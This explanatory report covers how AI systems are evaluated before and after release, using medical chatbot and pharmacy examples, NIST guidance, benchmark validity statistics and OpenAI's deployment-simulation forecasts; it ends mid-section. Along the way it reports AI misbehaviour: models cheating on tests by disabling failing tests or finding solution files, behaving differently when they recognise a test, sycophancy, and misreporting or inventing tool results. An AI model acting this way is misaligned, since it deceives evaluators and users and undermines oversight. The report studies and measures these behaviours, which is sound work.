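# Assessing AI systems against criteria, before and after release

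## What does it mean to evaluate an AI system before and after release?

AI evaluation means measuring how AI systems behave, and how their use affects people and society, to decide whether and how to use them. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) defines it in nearly those terms and adds that evaluators also try to anticipate behaviour they have not yet observed. Pre-deployment evaluation is testing before anyone puts a system into use. Post-deployment evaluation is any measurement of a system or its effects once it is at least partly in use. Monitoring is repeated or continuous post-deployment evaluation.

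An AI model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. People interact with an AI system, which combines one or more models with an interface, tools, filters and standing instructions. A medical advice chatbot, for instance, may combine a large language model (a model trained on text to produce text) with an instruction never to give a firm diagnosis and a connection to a clinic's appointment book. Changing the instruction or the connection can change the advice even if the model stays the same. The organisation that builds a model or system is its developer, and the one that puts it to use is its deployer. A hospital that offers patients a chatbot built on another company's model is a deployer. Third-party evaluators are independent of both the developer and the deployer.

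Finding faults can also require looking beyond the model. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of skin cancer detectors that are more accurate on lighter skin. Testing the model alone can reveal that gap, but evaluators need to study the workplace to learn how much weight people give to the output, and the population to learn whether whole groups end up with later treatment.

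### From a criterion to a decision

A criterion is a stated property that a system should have, such as "treats patients safely". Evaluators can't observe that directly, so they break it into things that someone can check by reading a conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each item in HealthBench, a set of test conversations from OpenAI, has a criterion, a positive or negative point value, and a mark for whether the reply met the criterion. The set has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

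*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to chatbots that act for the patient as well as talk. It tested ten models in the same system, with identical instructions and 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and requesting prescriptions in a mock clinic. Each model dealt with 1,200 simulated patients played by another language model. The grader, meaning the person, program or model that decides whether an output meets a criterion, was a pair of language models. They applied 102 criteria under six headings, including clinical safety and triage (judging how urgent a complaint is and what care it needs), and scored every conversation from 1 to 5 under each heading.

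A metric is the number that evaluators compute from such observations to stand for the criterion. Vatanparvar and colleagues computed two. A conversation passes a heading if the graders' average mark is at least 3, and the pass rate is the share of conversations that pass. The second metric is a weighted average of the six marks:

aggregate = (2.0 × safety + 1.6 × workflow + 1.4 × triage + 1.4 × helpfulness + 1.0 × task completion + 0.9 × conversation) ÷ 8.3

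A system can have a high aggregate score and still fail triage in many conversations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an aggregate score of 3.71, well above 3, but passed triage in only 36% of its conversations. Its high scores for completing tasks and conversing well offset its low scores on urgency. Vatanparvar and colleagues therefore propose using the aggregate to rank systems and warn against using it as a safety gate.

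A threshold is the value of a metric at which a decision changes. The mark of 3 is a threshold for a single conversation, and a decision about release needs another one for the system as a whole. Suppose a hospital will accept only a chatbot that passes clinical safety in at least 99% of conversations. It would accept OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which passed in 99%, and reject Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which passed in 98% but has a slightly higher aggregate score. A hospital that cared most about triage and required an 80% pass rate there would accept Opus, which passed 88%, and reject GPT-5.5, which passed 76%. The first hospital's decision depends on roughly a dozen conversations out of 1,200, which were graded by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 themselves.

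Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification was the right one. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe two hypothetical chatbots that illustrate the difference. Both receive the same patient and use their tools without error. One books an appointment without finding out how severe the symptoms are. The other asks first, notices a risky interaction between medicines and sends the patient to an urgent remote consultation. If the specification is only "carry out the patient's request correctly", the first chatbot meets it, and the mistake is in the specification.

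Validity is how far a measurement measures what its makers say it measures. Clinicians who reviewed the simulated patients used to test chatbots rated them as highly realistic overall, but noticed that some used phrases like "crisis level symptoms". A frightened person at home is likely to be vaguer, so a chatbot that copes with the simulated patients may not cope with a real one.

The evaluations described so far use criteria written in advance. Open-ended evaluation searches for behaviours or effects that nobody specified beforehand. An evaluator might read through conversations looking for anything odd, or try to provoke the system into misbehaving (red-teaming). Fixed criteria allow fair comparisons between systems and estimates of prevalence, the share of conversations, users or tasks in which a behaviour occurs. An open-ended search mostly produces examples without showing how common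 they are, and Burden and colleagues caution that a search that finds no flaws does not show that a system is safe. The two methods work well in sequence. Once a reader has caught a chatbot inventing references to clinical trials, evaluators can make "invents references" a criterion and measure how often it happens.

### Capability, propensity, reliability and impact

Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. In the most common safety failure in PatientAgentBench, chatbots recognised that a patient was suicidal but did not give the number of a crisis line. They very likely knew a number, so this was probably a failure of propensity rather than capability.

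Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the distinction into mathematics. They start from a standard formula in educational testing for the chance that someone with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ climbs from 0 to 1, and a sets how steeply. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, both too little and too much can cause failure, so they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

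P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the ends of the band in which it does no harm, and A scales the peak to 1. If u goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears and the formula reduces to the one for ability. One of the paper's examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). An over-cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, and either can make its mistake even if its arithmetic is right. A chatbot's readiness to send people to hospital can likewise be too low or too high.

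Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models towards or away from tendencies like this one. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and predictions based on both capability and propensity were more accurate than those based on either alone. The tendencies were measured with deliberately easy multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a conversation with a patient. Still, there is other evidence that capability and propensity can vary separately. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models under pressure turn to dangerous tools, and it found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour. Propensity is also harder to measure, because the evaluator wants to see how a model ordinarily behaves, and the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

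Reliability is how consistently a system behaves. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changes in wording or tools, predictability (whether the system's confidence matches its success) and safety (limits on the damage when it fails). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

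Their measure of consistency shows why an average success rate is not enough. For each task they take p, the share of runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. Suppose two chatbots both succeed 80% of the time. The first always handles four kinds of request correctly and always fails at a fifth, so every p is 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The second succeeds 80% of the time at every kind of request, so every p is 0.8 and its consistency is 0.36. A clinic can use the first by passing the fifth kind of request to a nurse, but this won't work for the second because it can fail at any kind.

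Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task. They found that across models released over about two years, overall reliability had improved only a little while accuracy had risen much faster. They used only two sets of tasks, one with 26 items, so the size of the gap is uncertain. PatientAgentBench ran each scenario once per model, so a hospital cannot tell from its pass rates whether the same patient would get the same answer tomorrow.

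Impact is what changes in the world because of the system. Measuring it requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the system. For the chatbot, this means estimating whether patients who used it reached the right care sooner than they would have otherwise. Simulated conversations can't establish this, however many are run, because they involve no real patients. Few studies measure impact. Of the roughly 125 evaluation papers that Burden and colleagues classified, 72 were benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and four measured real-world impact. They chose the papers for variety, not at random, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the field.

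### The two sides of release

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | Test writers, simulated users, samples of earlier requests | Production traffic: the real requests that users send, and the system's replies |
| Number of cases | Usually hundreds or thousands | As many as people generate, sometimes millions |
| Real users | None, or recruited testers | Present, with their own aims and habits |
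| Who holds the data | Whoever runs the test | The developer and deployer; outsiders usually depend on them |
| Can anyone still prevent harm? | Yes, by changing or withholding the system | Only further harm, by changing, restricting or withdrawing it |
| Counterfactual | None for effects in the world, except in trials with recruited participants | Only if comparable people go without the system or use another version |

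The number of cases matters most for rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about an 11% chance of appearing in a test of 1,200. In a million real conversations, it will appear about 100 times, though those cases may go unnoticed.

The source of the inputs affects what a score means. Vatanparvar and colleagues made two-thirds of their simulated cases complicated to strain the models. A triage pass rate of 88% on those patients does not predict the rate in an ordinary clinic, where the mix of complaints is different. The mix also changes over time. This is a form of drift, which is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or performance. A test that ended before release cannot detect later drift, which is partly why pre-release results do not always match performance in use.

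Release seldom happens all at once, although the table presents it that way. A developer may open a system to its own staff, then to invited testers, then to one country. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) presented a health feature for the company's chatbot on 7 January. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the version released to users in the United States on 23 July built on feedback from early testers. That feedback was post-deployment evaluation for the testers, who were already using the feature, but pre-deployment evaluation for everyone who first got access in July. A threshold can therefore apply each time a developer widens access. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before a system moves from a closed pilot to general use.

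### What there is to monitor

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws the same line in its March 2026 report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report counts a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation". It sorts monitoring into six categories, shown here with medical examples that are not NIST's.

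| Category | What evaluators measure | Example for a medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Urgent cases recognised after an update |
| Operational | Whether service stays steady across the infrastructure | Failures of the booking tool |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Whether patients realise that no doctor has read their message |
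| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Attempts to trick it into requesting controlled drugs |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Handling of health records under privacy law |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties of the system with wide downstream effects | Worse advice for some groups of patients, repeated across a population |

NIST staff drafted a first version of the categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models that they asked to classify the abstracts. Between April and May 2025 they held three workshops, one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements into categories, revising the categories as they went. Meanwhile, the reading list grew to 87 papers, none released after June 2025.

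The result reflects what practitioners and researchers were discussing at the time, which may differ from where the dangers lie. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a larger share of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that the difference in human factors may mean researchers have neglected how people and deployed systems interact. They also concede that the categories overlap, and they devote most of the report to obstacles to monitoring.

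To keep the work manageable, they limited it to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out social indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. The sixth category is therefore narrower than its name suggests, since full post-deployment evaluation also covers those wider effects. For example, if half the residents of a city start consulting a chatbot before they see a doctor, needless visits to emergency departments may rise or fall, and evaluators will not be able to tell which from the chatbot's own records.

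## How is a criterion turned into a score, and when can the score be trusted?

Suppose a hospital pharmacy is considering an AI system that drafts drug doses for pharmacists to check. The pharmacy will adopt it only if at least 75% of the drafts are correct, because below that level fixing mistakes would take longer than doing the work by hand. To find out whether the system meets this threshold, someone has to define "correct", choose test questions, fix the system's configuration, run it, grade the answers, combine the grades into a metric and compare the result with 75%.

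NIST covers tests like this in AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on benchmarks that a computer runs and grades. It released a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still cited the draft in July and adds more detailed advice for third-party evaluators. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the European Union.

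### From a property to a percentage

"Correct" needs a definition that two pharmacists would apply the same way. It could mean that the amount, unit and frequency all match the hospital's dosing manual. The International Network also advises evaluators to state what they have left out, which here might be whether the drug suits the patient, and to measure distinct components separately. A draft with the right amount and the wrong frequency still counts as wrong, but the pharmacy can see from the separate scores which part failed.

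The test questions are a sample of all the questions that pharmacists might ask. A random sample of last year's prescriptions would reflect ordinary work, but it might include very few newborns, for whom a small error can be dangerous. The pharmacy could deliberately include more of them, then weight each group by its share of real prescriptions when computing the overall score. It should still report each group's score separately, because the overall score can hide poor results in a small group. For example, if children account for 5% of prescriptions, and the system gets 50% of their doses and 82% of adults' doses right, the weighted score is about 80%.

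Evaluators also have to record exactly which system they tested, including the model version, the standing instructions, the tools, the safeguards, and settings such as temperature (how random the choice of words is) and reasoning effort (how much the model works through before it answers). They should record which company hosts the model too. The International Network warns that the same model can have materially different abilities on two hosts, for example because one stores the model's numbers at lower precision.

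The pharmacy wants to know how the system will perform as installed, so it should test that configuration. A safety agency may want to know the most that a model can do, and would try different instructions and settings until it found ones that worked well. Evaluators call this capability elicitation, and it needs separate questions from those used for the final score. Otherwise evaluators will pick whichever instructions happen to suit the test questions, and the score will be too high. The International Network describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, that leaves about 50 for the final score, too few for a precise estimate, so a pharmacy that wanted to tune its system would do better to write more.

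A small trial run can catch bugs before the full run. Evaluators should keep the complete logs as well as the average score, because a low score may come from refusals or misread instructions. Logs can also reveal cheating. The International Network's examples include models that search for the answers online, disable failing software tests or find solution files left in the test environment. Some logs contain remarks showing that the model has recognised the test, but a model may recognise this without mentioning it.

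Finally, the pharmacy combines the grades and applies its threshold. Mean accuracy suits a question about typical performance, while a risk assessment may call for worst-case results. The pharmacy should choose the metric and the decision rule before it sees any scores, or it will be tempted to pick the ones that give the answer it wanted.

### Graders and their errors

| Grader | Where it works well | Typical errors |
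|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Questions with one short answer | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected format, passes lucky guesses and repeats mistakes in the answer key |
| Software test | Code, and tasks with a checkable end result, such as a changed booking | Misses faults outside the test's coverage and passes systems that exploit a loophole |
| Expert with a rubric (a written scoring guide) | Long answers that need judgement | Experts read the guide differently, get tired and cost too much to grade everything |
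| Another model | Large numbers of long answers | May favour a certain style or its own answers, vary between runs and share blind spots with the model under test |

Exact matching is by far the most common scoring method. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 81% used exact matching for at least some items, while 17% used model graders and 13% used human ratings. Some public rankings instead use votes by users, which need no answer key but measure preference. A risk of relying so heavily on automatic grading is that evaluators end up testing whatever a machine can score easily.

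A grader that looks objective can be badly wrong. In τ-bench, simulated customers ask an airline's AI system for refunds and booking changes, and software compares the final state of the booking database with the correct one. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong target answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy markedly for all models. It also brought the models' stated confidence closer to their actual success rate, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

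The review by Bean and colleagues itself shows how much experts can disagree. Its 29 reviewers followed a detailed coding guide, but their agreement on the 46 papers coded twice averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The team also used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to screen out irrelevant papers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of relevant papers it found with the share of its selections that were relevant, was 84% against human labels on 50 papers. That was good enough for a first filter that only removed papers, though it may have removed some relevant ones.

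The International Network recommends the same kind of check for any model grader: compare it with human judgements on a representative sample, and consider using several graders and measuring how often they agree. Suppose a model grader passes 95% of correct dose drafts but also 10% of incorrect ones. If 80% of the drafts are really correct, the reported score is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78%

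For a system that is right 90% of the time, the reported score is 86.5%, and a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. The distortion is small here because the two kinds of error partly cancel. But when the behaviour being measured is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases, and evaluators have to correct for them.

### Does the score measure the right property?

Perfect grading does not help if the questions test the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues examined this aspect of validity, called construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Using keyword searches and screening, they narrowed these to 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Nearly all had a weakness in their definitions, tasks, metrics or claims. The review makes eight recommendations, illustrated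 here with the drug-dose test.

| Recommendation | What the reviewers found | In the drug-dose test |
|---|---|---|
| Define the property | 22% had no definition, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contestable | Say which manual decides what is correct |
| Measure only that property | 21% required a special answer format, which can itself cause failures | Check whether "wrong" doses are really formatting errors |
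| Choose representative tasks | 12% relied entirely on readily available data, and another 27% did so in part | Sample real prescriptions, including unusual patients |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | About four in ten reused earlier material | Say which questions come from published exams and what those exams leave out |
| Prepare for contamination | No overall figure | Keep some questions private |
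| Use statistics to compare models | 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | Report an interval with the score |
| Analyse the errors | No overall figure | Read the wrong drafts and sort them by cause |
| Justify the test's validity | 53% offered evidence | Compare scores with the corrections that pharmacists make in a pilot |

Reused exam questions can look like a reasonable sample and still mislead. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers, which are harder for language models. A dosing exam for students could have the same problem if all its patients weigh a convenient 50 or 60 kilograms.

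Whether a skill belongs in a test depends on the claim the score is meant to support. A model can fail a problem in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems, by misreading it, reasoning badly or getting the arithmetic wrong. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but see less support for treating it as a test of logical reasoning. They suggest letting models answer with an expression that software then evaluates, so that arithmetic slips do not lower a score meant to reflect reasoning. The pharmacy should keep the arithmetic in its test, because a wrong multiplication produces a wrong dose.

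One way to check such wider claims is to compare the scores with those on other tests. They should correlate strongly with scores on tests of the same property (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of different properties (discriminant validity). If scores on the dose test tracked general reading comprehension scores more closely than scores on another dose test, the pharmacy should question whether its test measures what it was meant to.

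The percentages in the review mostly describe what researchers did and reported. A benchmark can measure its property well even if its makers never explained why, and the review does not estimate how far any score was off. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything published after 2024. The review is good evidence that weak practices were common in academic work, but a hospital can't use it to decide how much to discount a particular score.

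### Contamination and saturation

A system may score well because the test questions, or close copies of them, were in its model's training data. This is called contamination. Public benchmarks are especially prone to it, and Bean and colleagues think it is likely even when developers act in good faith. GSM8K is a probable case, since models scored significantly lower on a new set of similar questions. The pharmacy could run a similar test by changing the patient's weight in each published exam question so that the correct dose changes too. If the score fell from 95% to 80%, memorization would be a likely explanation. Adding more questions from the same exam would make the score look more precise without correcting the inflation.

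Keeping test questions private helps keep them out of training data. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*; PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). It begins with models that handle both images and text. Test makers can also generate fresh questions by computer, or put a unique string of characters in the test files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. None of this fully solves the problem, because developers who keep adjusting their methods to raise the score on a popular benchmark will gradually tailor those methods to that benchmark, even if no question leaks.

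A test is saturated when the strongest models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. If two systems get 197 and 199 questions right out of 200, a couple of mistakes in the answer key could account for the difference. A saturated test can still show that a system meets a minimum standard, but even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the failure rate. A system that fails 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 200 out of 200, because 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A pharmacy that required a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would need thousands of questions to establish it.

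### How precise is a score of 80%?

Suppose the system gets 160 of 200 dose questions right. Its score is 80%, above the pharmacy's threshold of 75%, but another 200 questions would probably have given a slightly different score. If the questions are an independent random sample, the typical size of that variation is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.028

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, or about 5.5 points, so it runs from 74.5% to 85.5%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. The threshold is just inside the interval, so the system has not clearly met it. If its true rate were exactly 75%, it would get 160 or more questions right about 6% of the time.

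The International Network recommends power analysis, which means working out in advance how many items a test needs. If the system's true rate is 80%, the pharmacy would need roughly 500 questions to have a four-in-five chance that the whole interval lies above 75%. It has to weigh the work of writing and grading another 300 questions against the consequences of a wrong decision.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are unrelated. Suppose that they come from 40 patients with five prescriptions each. If the system misreads a patient's kidney function, it may get all five doses wrong, so the five results carry less information than five results from different patients. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance (the square of the standard error) by

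1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per patient and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the variance triples and the interval widens from 5.5 points either way to 9.6. Repeated runs need similar care. Running 200 questions five times gives 1,000 answers, but if the system answers each question the same way every time, the extra 800 say nothing about how it would do on new questions.

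Comparing two systems on the same questions narrows the interval around the gap between their scores. Suppose the first system scores 80% on 200 questions and a rival scores 75%. If they had answered separate sets of 200 questions, the interval around the 5-point gap would be about 8 points either way, and the gap could easily be luck. But suppose they answered the same questions, and both were right or both were wrong on 180 of them. Of the other 20, the first system got 15 right and the rival got 5. The interval is then about 4.3 points either way, which puts the first system ahead by somewhere between 0.7 and 9.3 points. The interval shrinks because hard questions lower both scores, so the luck of drawing an easy or hard set largely cancels out.

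More elaborate methods also estimate the difficulty of each question. NIST's report AI 800-3 applied one family of these methods, generalised linear mixed models, to the results of 22 language models on three common benchmarks. It found that the mixed models often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. They can also show how much of the variation in results comes from differences between questions.

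### Success once and success every time

If a system succeeds on 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. This number matters when a job has eight steps that must all work, or when a patient needs eight correct doses. Evaluators write pass^k for the chance that all of k attempts succeed, and pass@k for the chance that at least one does. For this system, pass^8 is about 43% and pass@8 is over 99.99%. A programmer who can test eight pieces of code and keep one that works may reasonably care about pass@8, but it is a poor measure for a system that prescribes medicine, because it would count one correct dose out of eight as a success.

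The 43% figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If the system instead always fails at one in ten kinds of request and never at the others, eight attempts at a randomly chosen kind will all succeed 90% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times to see how often AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, repeat a success. They used the 26 airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also asked each model after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded.

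All 15 models often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so much of this variation came from technical causes, such as rounding and the way servers process requests in batches. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Most models handled tool failures well. Surprisingly, rewording was often a bigger problem. Several models became much less accurate on GAIA when the same requests were written in casual language with typos and abbreviations.

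Recent models were generally better at estimating their overall success rate, though they remained overconfident on the airline tasks. On GAIA, their confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones noticeably better than that of earlier models, and some of the newest models were worse at this. If dose drafts followed the same pattern, pharmacists could not safely check only the drafts that the system marked as doubtful.

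Newer models broke the airline's rules less often. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, and severe violations were rare. A language model identified and rated the violations, so these figures are also subject to the risks of model grading. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Reliability may not improve automatically as models become more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from that point. They measure consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the model's success rate on a task. By this measure, a model with 95% average accuracy has a consistency of at least 0.81, so very high accuracy largely ensures consistency. At lower accuracy, consistency can fall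 as a model improves, because a model that always fails a task has a consistency of 1 on it and becomes less consistent when it starts to succeed occasionally. The researchers suspect that this is why some models were more consistent on the hardest tasks. It may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The study also ran each task only five times. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, its true consistency on that task is 0, but with five runs the formula gives 0.2 on average. The study used only one agent design per benchmark, and a higher temperature might have made the results even less consistent. These limits make the exact scores uncertain, but they do not undermine the finding that the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next.

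The same research group wants official guidance to reflect this. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises the draft for recommending that evaluators report uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual items and qualify their claims. It objects that the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision, and argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. It also asks for tests with reworded instructions and reports of worst-case outcomes. The group is recommending its own approach, and running every test five times costs five times as much, which matters to a small evaluator. How much repetition is worth paying for depends partly on whether a person reviews the system's work. The comment points out that 90% accuracy may be enough with such review and inadequate for a system that acts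 alone. The pharmacy's threshold of 75% is defensible only because pharmacists check every draft.

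## How well do tests before release predict behaviour in use?

A test score can be precise, correctly graded and valid for the questions in the test, but still predict poorly what happens once people use the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, calls this mismatch the "evaluation gap".

Tests before release can fail to predict behaviour in use because evaluators test only for the failures they have thought of. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for flattery when it shipped the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later case in which limited use by the company's own staff exposed failures that its existing tests had missed. Test prompts can also be unrepresentative of real use. A model that misbehaves on 10% of deliberately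 difficult prompts might do so in one real conversation in 100 or one in 100,000. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which is known as evaluation awareness.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on all of these causes. The researchers work at OpenAI and studied the company's own models, using conversations that outsiders cannot inspect. But they made forecasts that could turn out wrong, and reported where they were wrong.

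### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation starts with recent conversations between users and an older model, say GPT-5.2. Software picks user messages at random and deletes everything after each one, including the older model's reply. The candidate for release, say GPT-5.4, then writes a new reply.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add any important ones to their list, write a fixed grading instruction for each item and have a model grade the replies. They use the share of replies that show a behaviour to forecast how common it will be after release. Once the candidate is released, the same graders score its real replies, and the researchers compare the observed rate with the forecast.

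Replaying more traffic widens coverage, so nobody has to write a new set of prompts for each failure. The sample reflects ordinary use, and the messages contain few signs of a test because real people wrote them.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. They left out enterprise accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those.

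The study covered 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as help with violent crime or replies that reinforce delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. GPT-5 Thinking graded all of them, so the rates reported for actual use also depend on one model's judgements.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The set covers nine of the content categories. The other forecast assumed that each behaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

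The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, the day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the forecasts pre-registered. The team did register them before seeing the outcomes, but readers could take the term to mean that they were finished before release.

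### How good were the forecasts?

At the simplest level, a developer might want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across the nine content categories and three releases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, which none of the models produced in response to those prompts, so the test could not show a change. In the other ten cases, it indicated a rise or fall and was right seven times. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

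The simulation also predicts actual rates. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because behaviours that are common in one model tend to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Some individual forecasts are more informative, and this table gives their rates per 100,000 replies.

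| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassing content | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browsing tool to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behaviour 21-fold, predicting that it would almost disappear when in fact it tripled. But the simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as its predecessor, which no forecast based on old rates could have done.

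To compare whole sets of forecasts, Williams and colleagues measured how surprising the real counts were under each one. If a forecast gives a rate f, and a behaviour then occurs K times in N replies, its loss is

loss = −[K ln f + (N − K) ln(1 − f)]/N

Lower scores are better, and a forecast near zero is penalised heavily if the behaviour turns out to be fairly common. Averaged over the 20 behaviours, the simulation did no better than assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66). Its success on tool results and its failure on untrue statements almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

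The researchers point out that the simulation did better when the real rate changed a lot. It beat the unchanged-rate forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. OpenAI reasonably considers large changes the most important to predict, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them. A developer can only see where the forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, it differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and in three of them (calculator hacking, untrue statements and harassment) the real rate moved in the opposite direction. It is safer to compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, as the researchers did when predicting direction, because errors common to both should largely cancel.

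The simulation also predicted rates better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. The average advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmation because it includes corrections they made after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts registered before release, the advantage could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged Challenging Prompts, which were not designed to estimate rates. To get a rate from them, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of only three earlier models.

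### Why some forecasts missed

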